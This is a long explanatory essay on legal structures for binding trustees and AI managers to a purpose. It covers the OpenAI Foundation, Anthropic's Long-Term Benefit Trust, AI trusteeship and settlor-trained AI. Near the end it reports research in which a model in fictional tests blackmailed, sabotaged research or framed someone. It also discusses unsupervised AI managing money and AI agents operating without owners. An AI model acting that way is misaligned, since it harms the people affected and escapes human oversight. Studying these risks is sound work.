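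Nobody has tracked a large group of trusts for decades to see which trustees obeyed, and most known cases come from disputes that reached a court or a newspaper. Those cases still suggest that the best protection is a group of living people who benefit from a specific term of the trust, not just from its money. For example, Marin County's charities would have lost grants if the Buck Trust had begun spending elsewhere, and the limit to Marin has survived.

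Trustees are also easier to hold to a trust's terms when outsiders can recognize a breach. Anyone can tell whether a grant went to Marin, and Philadelphia's plan to spend Franklin's money on tourism caused an outcry as soon as people heard of it. But few people outside a bank can tell whether it invested prudently. An AI manager that made thousands of small decisions a day would be even harder to check, and legal penalties might not affect it.

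Even with publicity, people who object to a trustee's actions can do little without standing, the legal right to sue. The Barnes Foundation's opponents knew about the move and cared deeply about it, but the judge ruled that they had no right to challenge it. A settlor can reduce this risk by naming an enforcer in the trust instrument, giving them access to the accounts and money for lawyers, and providing for a successor whom neither the trustee nor the family chooses. Most American purpose trust statutes are only a few decades old, so few enforcers have had to hand over to someone who never knew the settlor.

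## What have the legal structures over OpenAI and Anthropic held in place?

Legal structures of this kind govern OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most valuable businesses in the world. A charity controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and a purpose trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both bodies have kept their formal power, but neither has yet won an open dispute with its company's leaders. When OpenAI's board tried in 2023, it lost within four days.

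No AI system serves as a trustee, director or enforcer in either structure, so the two cases test how well the law holds the human owners of AI to a public purpose. Anyone who wanted to bind an AI manager would still have to decide how to word the purpose, who may enforce it and who may change it.

### OpenAI's path from charity to shareholder

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founders wrote into its certificate of incorporation that its technology would benefit the public and that it would not operate for anyone's private gain. They also promised to try to release the technology openly, but only "when applicable".

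Donations could not pay for the computing power the research needed, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's directors could also dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and on November 17, 2023 they did, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, a major investor, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The employee revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back four days after his dismissal, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

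OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But no charter can stop employees from resigning, and OpenAI would have lost most of its value without its staff.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The restructuring removed the caps on returns. In exchange, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

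Whether this exchange was good for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors and employees to a total of $2 trillion, with the nonprofit getting everything above that.

| OpenAI's total value | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
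| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $2 trillion figure is invented, and the comparison leaves out both the warrant and any new shares that would dilute the 26 percent. But the pattern holds for any total. The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if AI makes it enormously rich, which is the outcome the founders had in mind when they created the caps.

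### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states oversee its charitable assets. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. The attorneys general's involvement changed the outcome, and OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

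Kathy Jennings of Delaware then issued a statement that she did not object to the revised plan, and Rob Bonta of California signed an agreement with the company. The main conditions were:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission and must disregard shareholders' profits.
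- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of an AI model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, who wrote a paper on AI companies' governance with Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, doubts that this changes much. He told Gioino that the directors are not really more constrained than they were in 2023. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the company's supervisors would mostly be supervising themselves. Fried also says that Altman selected the current board.

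Fried expects little trouble from the present directors, but thinks a structure like this must work for decades and under less agreeable successors. The structure could also change sooner. If investors objected to the Foundation's powers when OpenAI tried to sell shares to the public, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax the 2025 terms.

OpenAI shortened its statement of purpose during the restructuring, removing the word "safely". Fried considers this a minor change because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. If he is right, the conditions negotiated with public officials now protect the purpose better than OpenAI's wording does. That protection depends on elected officials in two states, and the Hershey sale showed how an election can affect an attorney general's view of what a charity is for.

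### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose. He argued, among other things, that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that Altman and others had broken it by turning the nonprofit's work into a business that enriched investors and insiders. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts the value of the suit at $150 billion.

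On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disregarded its verdict, but she accepted it and the claim failed.

The case therefore never settled whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or, if they did, whether OpenAI's leaders broke its terms. Unless an appeal court revives the case, there will be no ruling on whether a donor can hold an AI company to the purpose for which it first raised money.

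Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when an organization departs from its purpose gradually, because the right to sue over each departure lasts only a few years, even if the purpose is permanent. OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took much larger sums from Microsoft in the following years and removed the profit caps in 2025. A donor who sued at the start could have shown little harm, since the nonprofit still had full control and a claim to all profits above the caps. By the time the harm was obvious, the deadline to sue could have passed.

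### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic was a business from the start. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust under Delaware law with places for five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangement is meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single Class T share, which earns no profits and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

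The trustees gained this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which they would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trustees first became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

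The trustees soon lost their majority on the board, when Jay Kreps, one of the four directors they had chosen, resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties. Although the trustees had the right to a majority, they had still not replaced Kreps about five months later, in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

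Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and elect their own successors by majority vote. Before an election, they must notify the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Notice is much weaker than a veto, but it gives the company a chance to object before the trustees choose.

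At the time of the offering, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

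The trustees' influence on the company is also indirect. They choose directors and give advice, but according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic must also tell them in advance about certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives them time to act through the directors they chose.

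### What changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, capped at 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
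| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |

The founders control the general vote, which decides most shareholder business and elects three directors. The trustees choose the other four. Public investors have almost no say, and Anthropic warned them of this before they bought. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that the offering strengthened the founders but left the trustees their majority.

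Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's version is unusually durable because new shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 percent, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other stock. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes.

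The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's Class T share has no end date. Once the founders' votes end, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace them quickly. Even if someone outside the trust obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose. The arrangement thus shifts power from the founders to the trustees after the first generation, when the founders can no longer explain their intentions.

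Much less of the money is bound to a public purpose. The trust has no right to Anthropic's profits. The company placed 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 percent of its stock, in a separate Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The fund can give to charities or support Anthropic's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

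The founders have promised more than that. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. At the offer price, the seven pledges together were worth roughly $112 billion. But a pledge is weaker than a transfer to a trust, because each founder still owns the shares until they hand them over, and the public purpose depends on that person's continued goodwill.

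### Who can overrule the trustees?

Anthropic called its trust an experiment and left ways to change it. Under the terms the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described in 2023, the trustees and the company could agree on amendments. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as the trustees gained power.

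Anthropic's charter contains no such override. In the version that loops examined in October 2026, turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. Any power to dissolve the trust against the trustees' wishes must therefore come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal still described the agreement's terms as undisclosed.

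Mowshowitz reads the October 26 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This would make the employees' Class E shares important, although they carry votes only on limited matters. Zinner also mentions that one of the trustees' four board seats needs an additional approval.

These changes affect the best-known defense of Anthropic's design. Fried had praised the design in June because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. He called this power a kill switch and thought it would make the trustees careful, since they would not want to lose their positions. But public investors now have less than half of the general vote. If the supermajority rule survived the offering and counts those votes, investors cannot end the trust without the founders. The company's own leaders and staff would then be best placed to remove the trustees who are supposed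 to check them.

The right to enforce Anthropic's trust may rest with the company and its shareholders. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. Delaware law also lets shareholders with a minimum stake sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance its purposes. Members of the public, who are meant to benefit, cannot sue on either basis. If the trustees became too friendly with Anthropic's management, few of those able to sue them would have a reason to do so.

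### Do mission guardians help the mission?

Fried and Reiter make the broader argument against both structures that people with the power to override investors for the sake of a mission can damage the mission as well as the investors. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 and accepted a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission.

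In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever objected, several US states sold almost $1 billion of its securities, and its market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever responded in 2022 by overriding the directors and giving the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which was the outcome the directors had wanted to prevent. Unilever later separated from its ice cream business.

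The fall in Unilever's value is weak evidence of what the dispute cost because, unlike Klick and Sitkoff's figure for Hershey, it includes general market movements. The permanent license is better evidence because it shows directly that the directors failed to achieve their own aims.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The board removed Altman partly over safety, according to press reports, but he returned to his post, the safety-minded directors left, and several leading safety researchers went to work elsewhere. Stokel-Walker adds that the reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. If safety was not the main reason, the episode shows less about mission guardians than about how hard it is to dismiss a popular chief executive.

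Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever given guardians this kind of power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The count depends on a narrow definition. The Hershey Trust can also outvote outside shareholders, but it was never meant to decide what kind of company Hershey should be. Patagonia's purpose trust protects a mission, but it has no outside investors to override. These examples suggest that guardians last longer when they own the business or when no investor stands to lose from their decisions.

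Defenders of Anthropic's structure can reply that trustees can be useful without winning a public fight. Fried himself expects the trustees to push the company in a certain direction and back off before they go too far. Anthropic's founders also chose their arrangement deliberately, whereas OpenAI had to fit outside investors around an existing charity. Investors paid about $81 billion in the public offering for shares with almost no control, so a mission structure need not keep a company from raising money.

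The founders justify their own votes in the filing by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology better than any outside trustee, and their 50.1 percent protects the company from shareholders who care only about profit. But each founder held ordinary shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, while the trustees have no financial stake. If safety and profit conflicted, the trustees would have less to lose from choosing safety.

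Critics have the stronger argument about transparency. Nobody can judge how firmly a trust binds a company without knowing who may amend it, and Anthropic ran its trust for more than three years without publishing the agreement. The critics' claim that the trustees would give in under pressure is harder to assess, because the trustees and the company have not been in open conflict.

### How the two structures compare

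| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity | Keep Anthropic to responsible AI development for humanity's long-term benefit |
| Formal power | Appoints and removes all the company's directors; can halt a model's release | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| Right to profits | About 26% of the company in October 2025 | None |
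| Enforcer | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders, under the 2023 terms |
| Who can change the rules | OpenAI, after notifying the attorneys general | The trustees with the company, or a shareholder supermajority without them, under the 2023 terms |
| Record under pressure | Dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and lost; kept control in 2025 after officials intervened | No open dispute so far |

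OpenAI has the stronger enforcer, because two public officials with no shares in the company could refuse to approve its plans. The nonprofit kept control largely because they were involved. Anthropic's trust has no comparable protection, but Anthropic's overseers are more separate from the business than OpenAI's, since the trustees do not sit on the company's board and own none of its stock. The settlor of a new structure could combine the two by choosing independent overseers and giving a public official the right to enforce the terms.

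Both purposes are so broad that a breach would be difficult to prove. Releasing a powerful model early might benefit humanity or endanger it, and the company's leaders could sincerely argue either side. Some of the attorneys general's conditions are easier to check, as Mrs. Buck's limit to Marin County was. Counting the Foundation directors who have no seat on the company's board is easier than judging whether OpenAI's directors gave safety enough weight in a particular decision.

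## Can an AI lawfully be a trustee or manage a trust's assets?

An AI system cannot be a trustee under present American or English law, but it can do much of a trustee's work. A trustee must be able to hold title to property, owe duties to the beneficiaries and answer to them in court. Software cannot do this because, unlike people and companies, it is not a legal person and so cannot have rights or duties of its own. The rules are looser about who or what chooses the trust's investments.

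If Ruth had tried to transfer her shares to an AI system instead of a bank, she would still own them, because nobody would have received the title. If she had named the AI as trustee in her will, a court would normally appoint a replacement, since a trust does not fail merely because it lacks a trustee.

### Solum's thought experiment

The law professor Lawrence Solum explored this rule in a 1992 article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. In his thought experiment, an AI system starts out helping a human trustee and gradually takes over nearly all the work. Eventually a settlor asks why the trust needs a human at all.

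Solum considered two main objections to an AI serving as trustee. An AI could not pay compensation or suffer punishment for breaking the trust's terms, though he thought insurance could cover the compensation. It might also lack the judgment to handle unforeseen events. A settlor could reserve those decisions for a human, but that person would then look more like the real trustee than the AI.

The early part of Solum's story is becoming common practice. In *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, the estate lawyer Matthew Erskine (2026) cites a UBS survey of 317 family offices (private firms that each manage one family's wealth). More than 80 percent expected to invest in AI within two to three years.

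### Brown's case for operational tasks only

Lloyd Brown, a law lecturer, argued in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that English trustees should use AI only for operational tasks, such as keeping records, monitoring investments and calculating each beneficiary's share. He wants people to make every decision that calls for discretion.

Some of his reasons come directly from legal doctrine. An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot owe fiduciary duties. The law also assumes that a trustee's delegates are legal persons. These rules would exclude even an AI that outperformed every human trustee, but Parliament could change them with a new definition.

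Other reasons depend on what AI can do. Brown relies on cases in which trustees had to look beyond simple arithmetic. In a 1987 case, a beneficiary was entitled to 46/80 of a trust's shares in a company that owned a £3 million hotel, and five others shared the rest. Dividing the shares in those proportions would have given that beneficiary control of the company, and a controlling stake is worth more per share. To be fair to everyone, the court had the shares sold on the open market.

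Brown thinks AI cannot yet make such decisions well, but he does not test any AI system on them. The extra value of a controlling stake is a standard idea in business valuation, so it would be surprising if software failed to account for it. Claims about what AI cannot do also go out of date quickly.

His remaining argument is that trust law depends on human conscience. But courts have long accepted banks as trustees, and a bank has no conscience apart from that of its staff, so the law cannot require every trustee to have a conscience of its own. Conscience may still be a good reason to insist that a person make the important decisions, and improving the software would not change that.

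Brown is right about present law. But he also says AI must stay in an operational role "no matter how advanced" it becomes, and only the argument from conscience can support that claim. Anselmo Reyes, one of the writers he criticizes, thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee for many trusts, with human protectors to assist it and some changes to the law.

### Four lawful routes to AI control

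A settlor or trustee can already give an AI system considerable control without making it a trustee. The table shows where each way of doing this falls among the four levels of delegation, from an AI that only advises to one that decides alone.

| Route | How much control the AI can have | Who remains liable |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee uses AI as a tool | It advises, or trades within limits | The trustee, as for any other decision |
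| The trustee delegates to an investment firm that uses AI | It trades within limits | The firm, if careless; the trustee, if it chose, instructed or reviewed the firm carelessly |
| A trust director relies on AI | Nominal human sign-off, or the AI alone if the trust's terms and state law allow it | The director, unless the terms waive this; the trustee, usually only for willful misconduct |
| A company serves as trustee and must follow an AI | The AI decides alone | The company, up to the value of its own assets |

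The simplest route is for Ruth's bank to use AI as a tool. An officer can weigh the AI's recommendations, or the bank can set limits and let the AI trade within them. Approving recommendations without weighing them is legally riskier than it looks, because trustees must use their own judgment. The bank would be safer if it set clear limits and checked the results.

### Delegation and the meaning of "agent"

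American trustees once had to do personally whatever they could reasonably do themselves. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute from 1994, lets them delegate investment decisions to an agent. By 2008, 44 states and the District of Columbia had adopted versions of it. Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, explains what its three duties would mean for a trustee who wanted to delegate to AI:

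- Select the system carefully, by examining its past results, data, risk controls and conflicts of interest. This is difficult if nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions.
- Set the terms of the delegation, including which assets the system may buy, how much risk it may take and how much cash the trust needs. The trustee should keep control of the trust's objectives.
- Review the system's performance regularly, and check again when the supplier changes the underlying model.

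A trustee who meets these duties is not liable for the agent's mistakes, so it matters whether software can be the agent. Palkowski points out that the Act never defines "agent", and that courts have focused on how carefully the trustee delegated, not on the agent's characteristics. He concludes that an AI system could probably qualify.

Other parts of the Act make this doubtful. An agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and submits to the state's courts by accepting the work. Software cannot owe a duty or submit to a court. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 companion to the Restatement of Trusts, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

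Palkowski's reading could also leave beneficiaries unable to recover their losses. Suppose the bank chose an AI system carefully, gave it sensible limits and reviewed it on schedule, but the system still lost half of Ruth's fund. The bank would owe nothing, and the "agent" would have no money and could not be sued. It makes more sense to treat the firm that runs the AI as the agent. The bank should therefore contract with a firm that accepts the duty of care, and make sure the firm can pay for its mistakes.

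English law is clearer on this point. Brown explains in *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees* that the Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees appoint "any person" as their agent. Trustees must keep the arrangement under review, but they are not liable for the agent's defaults if they take proper care. Trustees of a private trust cannot use this power to delegate decisions about who receives the trust's money. So an investment firm could use AI to manage the shares, but could not let it choose between Daniel and the grandchildren.

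### Directed trusts

A directed trust gives some decisions to a trust director, who is someone other than the trustee. Erskine counts 47 states that allow directed trusts. Ruth could have left the shares with the bank, appointed her lawyer to direct the investments and told the lawyer to consult a particular AI system. The arrangement would also suit a settlor-trained AI, one trained on the settlor's own records and wishes, because the trust instrument could specify which questions to put to it.

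The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 model statute, requires a director to be a legal person, so the AI could not be the director. The Act generally gives a director the same fiduciary duties as a trustee. The bank must take reasonable steps to carry out the director's instructions, and is liable for following an instruction only if doing so would be willful misconduct.

Under these rules, Ruth's lawyer could let the AI make almost every investment decision but would have to answer for the results. A lawyer who approved the AI's choices without reviewing them could be liable for failing to supervise it. Some states let a trust's terms remove much of that liability.

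### Erskine's "fiduciary vacuum"

Erskine warns about trusts that combine AI direction with liability waivers and secrecy. In his example, a trust company holds a family's business and investments. The trust's terms:

- eliminate the duty of good faith and protect the trustee from most claims
- appoint an investment director who owes no fiduciary duties
- keep the beneficiaries from learning that the trust exists.

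The director then lets an AI system move the family's money without reviewing its decisions. If the system makes a disastrous mistake, the director has broken no fiduciary duty and the trustee has only followed instructions. The beneficiaries do not know they have anything to complain about. Erskine concludes that nobody is responsible and believes that several states already allow this combination.

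Erskine writes that South Dakota, Delaware and New Hampshire let a trust's terms restrict or even eliminate fiduciary duties. Tennessee no longer lists good faith among the duties a trust cannot waive. Delaware lets a trust's terms excuse everything short of willful misconduct, so those terms could protect a trustee who was grossly negligent in supervising an AI.

The danger is smaller in states that follow the model statutes closely. The Uniform Trust Code limits how far a trust's terms can waive the duty of good faith or excuse reckless indifference, and the Uniform Directed Trust Act extends those limits to directors. But a trustee can sometimes move a trust to a more permissive state, so a family cannot assume that the original protections will last.

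Erskine's example is hypothetical, and he cites no trust in which this has happened. The trustee in his example could still be liable for willful misconduct, but the secrecy makes that liability almost worthless. Ruth could avoid much of the danger by naming an independent enforcer who receives the accounts.

### A company that must follow an AI

A company can be a trustee, and its owners can largely decide how it reaches decisions. The owners of a limited liability company could sign an operating agreement (the contract that governs the company) that requires it to do whatever an AI system decides. The company would hold title to the trust's assets and owe a trustee's duties while the AI made its decisions.

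The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a version with no human owners. Someone forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement of this kind and transfers property to it. That person then resigns as the company's only member, leaving a company that can own property and make contracts under the AI's direction.

Under the model statute, these companies normally dissolve after 90 days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. A court might disagree, since the 90 days seem intended mainly for finding a new member.

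A memberless company would face further obstacles as a trustee. Businesses that offer trustee services to the public generally need a state license, and regulators expect people to be in charge. The company's operating agreement could not release it from its duties to the beneficiaries. If the AI ordered a payment that Ruth's terms prohibited, the company would have to violate either the trust or its own agreement, and it would have no owner to change the agreement.

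It might be easier to appoint the company as a trust director and leave the shares with a bank, because trust directors often do not need a license. But the beneficiaries could usually recover no more than the company owned, which is a weakness of any company set up to bear liability for an AI.

### What the personhood laws prohibit

Four states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), lawmakers in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022. The laws have little immediate effect because AI systems were not legal persons anyway. They mainly stop judges from recognizing AI as a legal person in future cases.

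Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars any governmental entity from granting or recognizing it. Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of legal persons other than individuals, so the ban also covers a status like a corporation's.

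The sponsors of Tennessee's law were worried about AI running companies. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI-powered robots that had become chief executives. But the law's official summary, reproduced by FastDemocracy, explains only that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software or machines, and does not mention who may manage a company.

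These laws leave all four routes open in principle, because a human or a company still holds title and owes the duties. Tennessee's definition makes it harder to argue that software can be an agent or a director where a statute requires a "person". The memberless company is the least certain case. A judge could treat it as an ordinary company that takes instructions from software, or as an attempt to give AI personhood indirectly. The wording of the laws favors the first view, since the company would be the legal person.

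A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would go much further by barring an AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company, or in a similar role. It would also prevent companies from using liability waivers to escape responsibility for direct harm caused by AI, which could close part of Erskine's gap.

However, the bill creates a new problem for trusts because it would attribute any assets that an AI manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating that AI. Read literally, this could mean that Ruth's shares belong to a software company. An exception for trust property would solve the problem.

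### Limited personhood or a human behind every AI?

Some researchers want to keep the option of giving AI a limited legal status. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up as it needs. For example, an AI could make contracts and face penalties without being able to vote.

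Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They suggest that a court could seize the AI's money or shut down its software, much as maritime law lets a court seize and sell a ship when the owner is out of reach.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes giving each AI agent an ID that links it to a legal entity with human oversight. AI agents should refuse to do business with any agent that lacks such a link. An entity backed only by other AI agents would not count, which would exclude a memberless company. AI agents would owe loyalty to the people they worked for but would have no legal rights.

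Hendrycks and colleagues want to postpone AI rights because the consequences could be irreversible. A person takes decades to raise, but a company can copy an AI agent in seconds, so AI agents with property rights could soon outnumber human owners. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) raises a similar concern about AI companions that inherit money. She asks whether a thousand of them could buy an island together, or become rich enough to move markets. She thinks that, for now, the law may be able to let an AI do no more than approve limited expenses for purposes its owner has set.

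An AI Frontiers article argues that legal status might instead make AI agents safer. An agent with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might encourage it to obey the law. The article accepts that nobody yet knows how well this would work, and opposes permanent bans partly for that reason.

The proposal to keep a human-backed entity behind every AI suits trusts better than limited personhood does. A trust already has a trustee whom the beneficiaries can sue and a court can replace, so someone can remain responsible for an AI that manages trust property. Letting the AI hold title would remove this protection and give the beneficiaries little in return. Limited personhood would be more useful for AI systems that already operate without an owner.

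But an ID would not ensure that anyone supervised the AI. A company with one inattentive director could meet the requirement, just as an officer can approve trades without reading them. The entity behind the AI would also need enough money to pay for losses, and a person with the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the AI.

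## Would an AI trained on the owner's wishes follow them better than a document?

An AI trained on the settlor's wishes could respond to events the settlor never considered, which a written trust instrument cannot do. But current models are much better at predicting what most people would want than how one person's wishes would differ. Where the settlor wrote down a clear view, the document is still the better guide.

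### How the proposal would work

In a 2025 magazine article, *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, the lawyers Steve Murphy and David Hirsch proposed training an AI on the settlor's emails, texts, social media posts, journals and answers to hypothetical scenarios (Murphy, 2025).

A developer could use this material in two ways. One is fine-tuning, which adjusts the numbers (called weights) that determine a model's behavior. The other is to leave the model unchanged and supply Ruth's records with each question, which makes it easier to move the records to a newer model later.

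After Ruth's death, the bank would describe a decision to the system and ask what she would have wanted. Murphy compares this to a "living letter of wishes". An ordinary letter of wishes is a note, usually not binding, that tells trustees how the settlor hopes they will use their discretion.

The trust instrument would determine how much weight the AI's answers carry. In Murphy's most cautious version, a human trustee reads them before deciding. Human co-trustees could instead share the decision with the AI. In the boldest version, a company serves as trustee, and its operating agreement requires a human manager to follow the AI while watching for errors.

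Murphy also suggests making the AI a trust director. Where a director must be a legal person, a human or company would have to serve as director and consult the AI. According to Erskine, many states do not require the director to be a fiduciary. In those states, a settlor could give the AI's answers great force while leaving the beneficiaries little protection.

In *The Fifth Inheritance*, Annino (2026) imagines similar systems outside family trusts. A foundation might ask one which causes a grandmother would have funded, or a family office might ask how its founder would have judged an investment.

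### One unforeseen event, four decision-makers

Suppose Ruth also left $2 million in trust for her descendants' medical treatment. Forty years after her death, healthy people are taking a new drug that slows aging. It costs $50,000 a year per person, and ten of her descendants want it. Paying for all ten would probably use up the fund within five years and leave nothing for descendants who fall ill later.

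A court reading the text would ask whether slowing aging counts as "medical treatment", and then what Ruth was trying to achieve. She wrote those words before the drug existed, so both sides could make a reasonable case. The process would be slow and expensive, but each side could be heard, the judge would have to give reasons, and the loser could appeal.

A human trustee with a letter of wishes could weigh the family's present needs against Ruth's hope that no descendant would go without care. A trust officer who had known her might remember that she gladly paid for vaccinations but refused to pay for cosmetic surgery. After forty years that officer would have retired, and the successor would have only the letter.

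A model frozen at Ruth's death would have her records but no information about the drug, so the bank would have to describe it and could influence the result through its choice of words. The model might treat the drug like a vaccination if the bank called it preventive medicine, or like cosmetic surgery if the bank called it a way to stay young.

**A model that the bank regularly replaced** would have the same records and current information on the drug's benefits and price. But if most people now regarded the drug as ordinary care, the model might attribute that view to Ruth, and the bank would then be following present-day opinion in her name.

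### The choice between a frozen model and a new one

A frozen model keeps whatever it captured of Ruth's values, but its knowledge goes out of date. The bank can supply new facts, though it would struggle to summarize forty years of social change. The bank would also need its own copy of the model, because the supplier might stop offering it.

Replacing the model solves the knowledge problem but may change the values, even if the bank gives each new version identical records. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. On unrelated subjects, the first copy favored cheaper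 art and transport, while the second favored pro-American political positions.

Ruth's records also fit more than one explanation. She paid for vaccinations but not cosmetic surgery, which could reflect a belief in preventing illness or a dislike of vanity. One model might pay for the aging drug and its successor might refuse, even though both models fit everything she did.

Recording the owner's reasons would help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well training at Anthropic carried over to new situations. They tested a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

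| Training material | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also included good ethical reasoning | About 3% |

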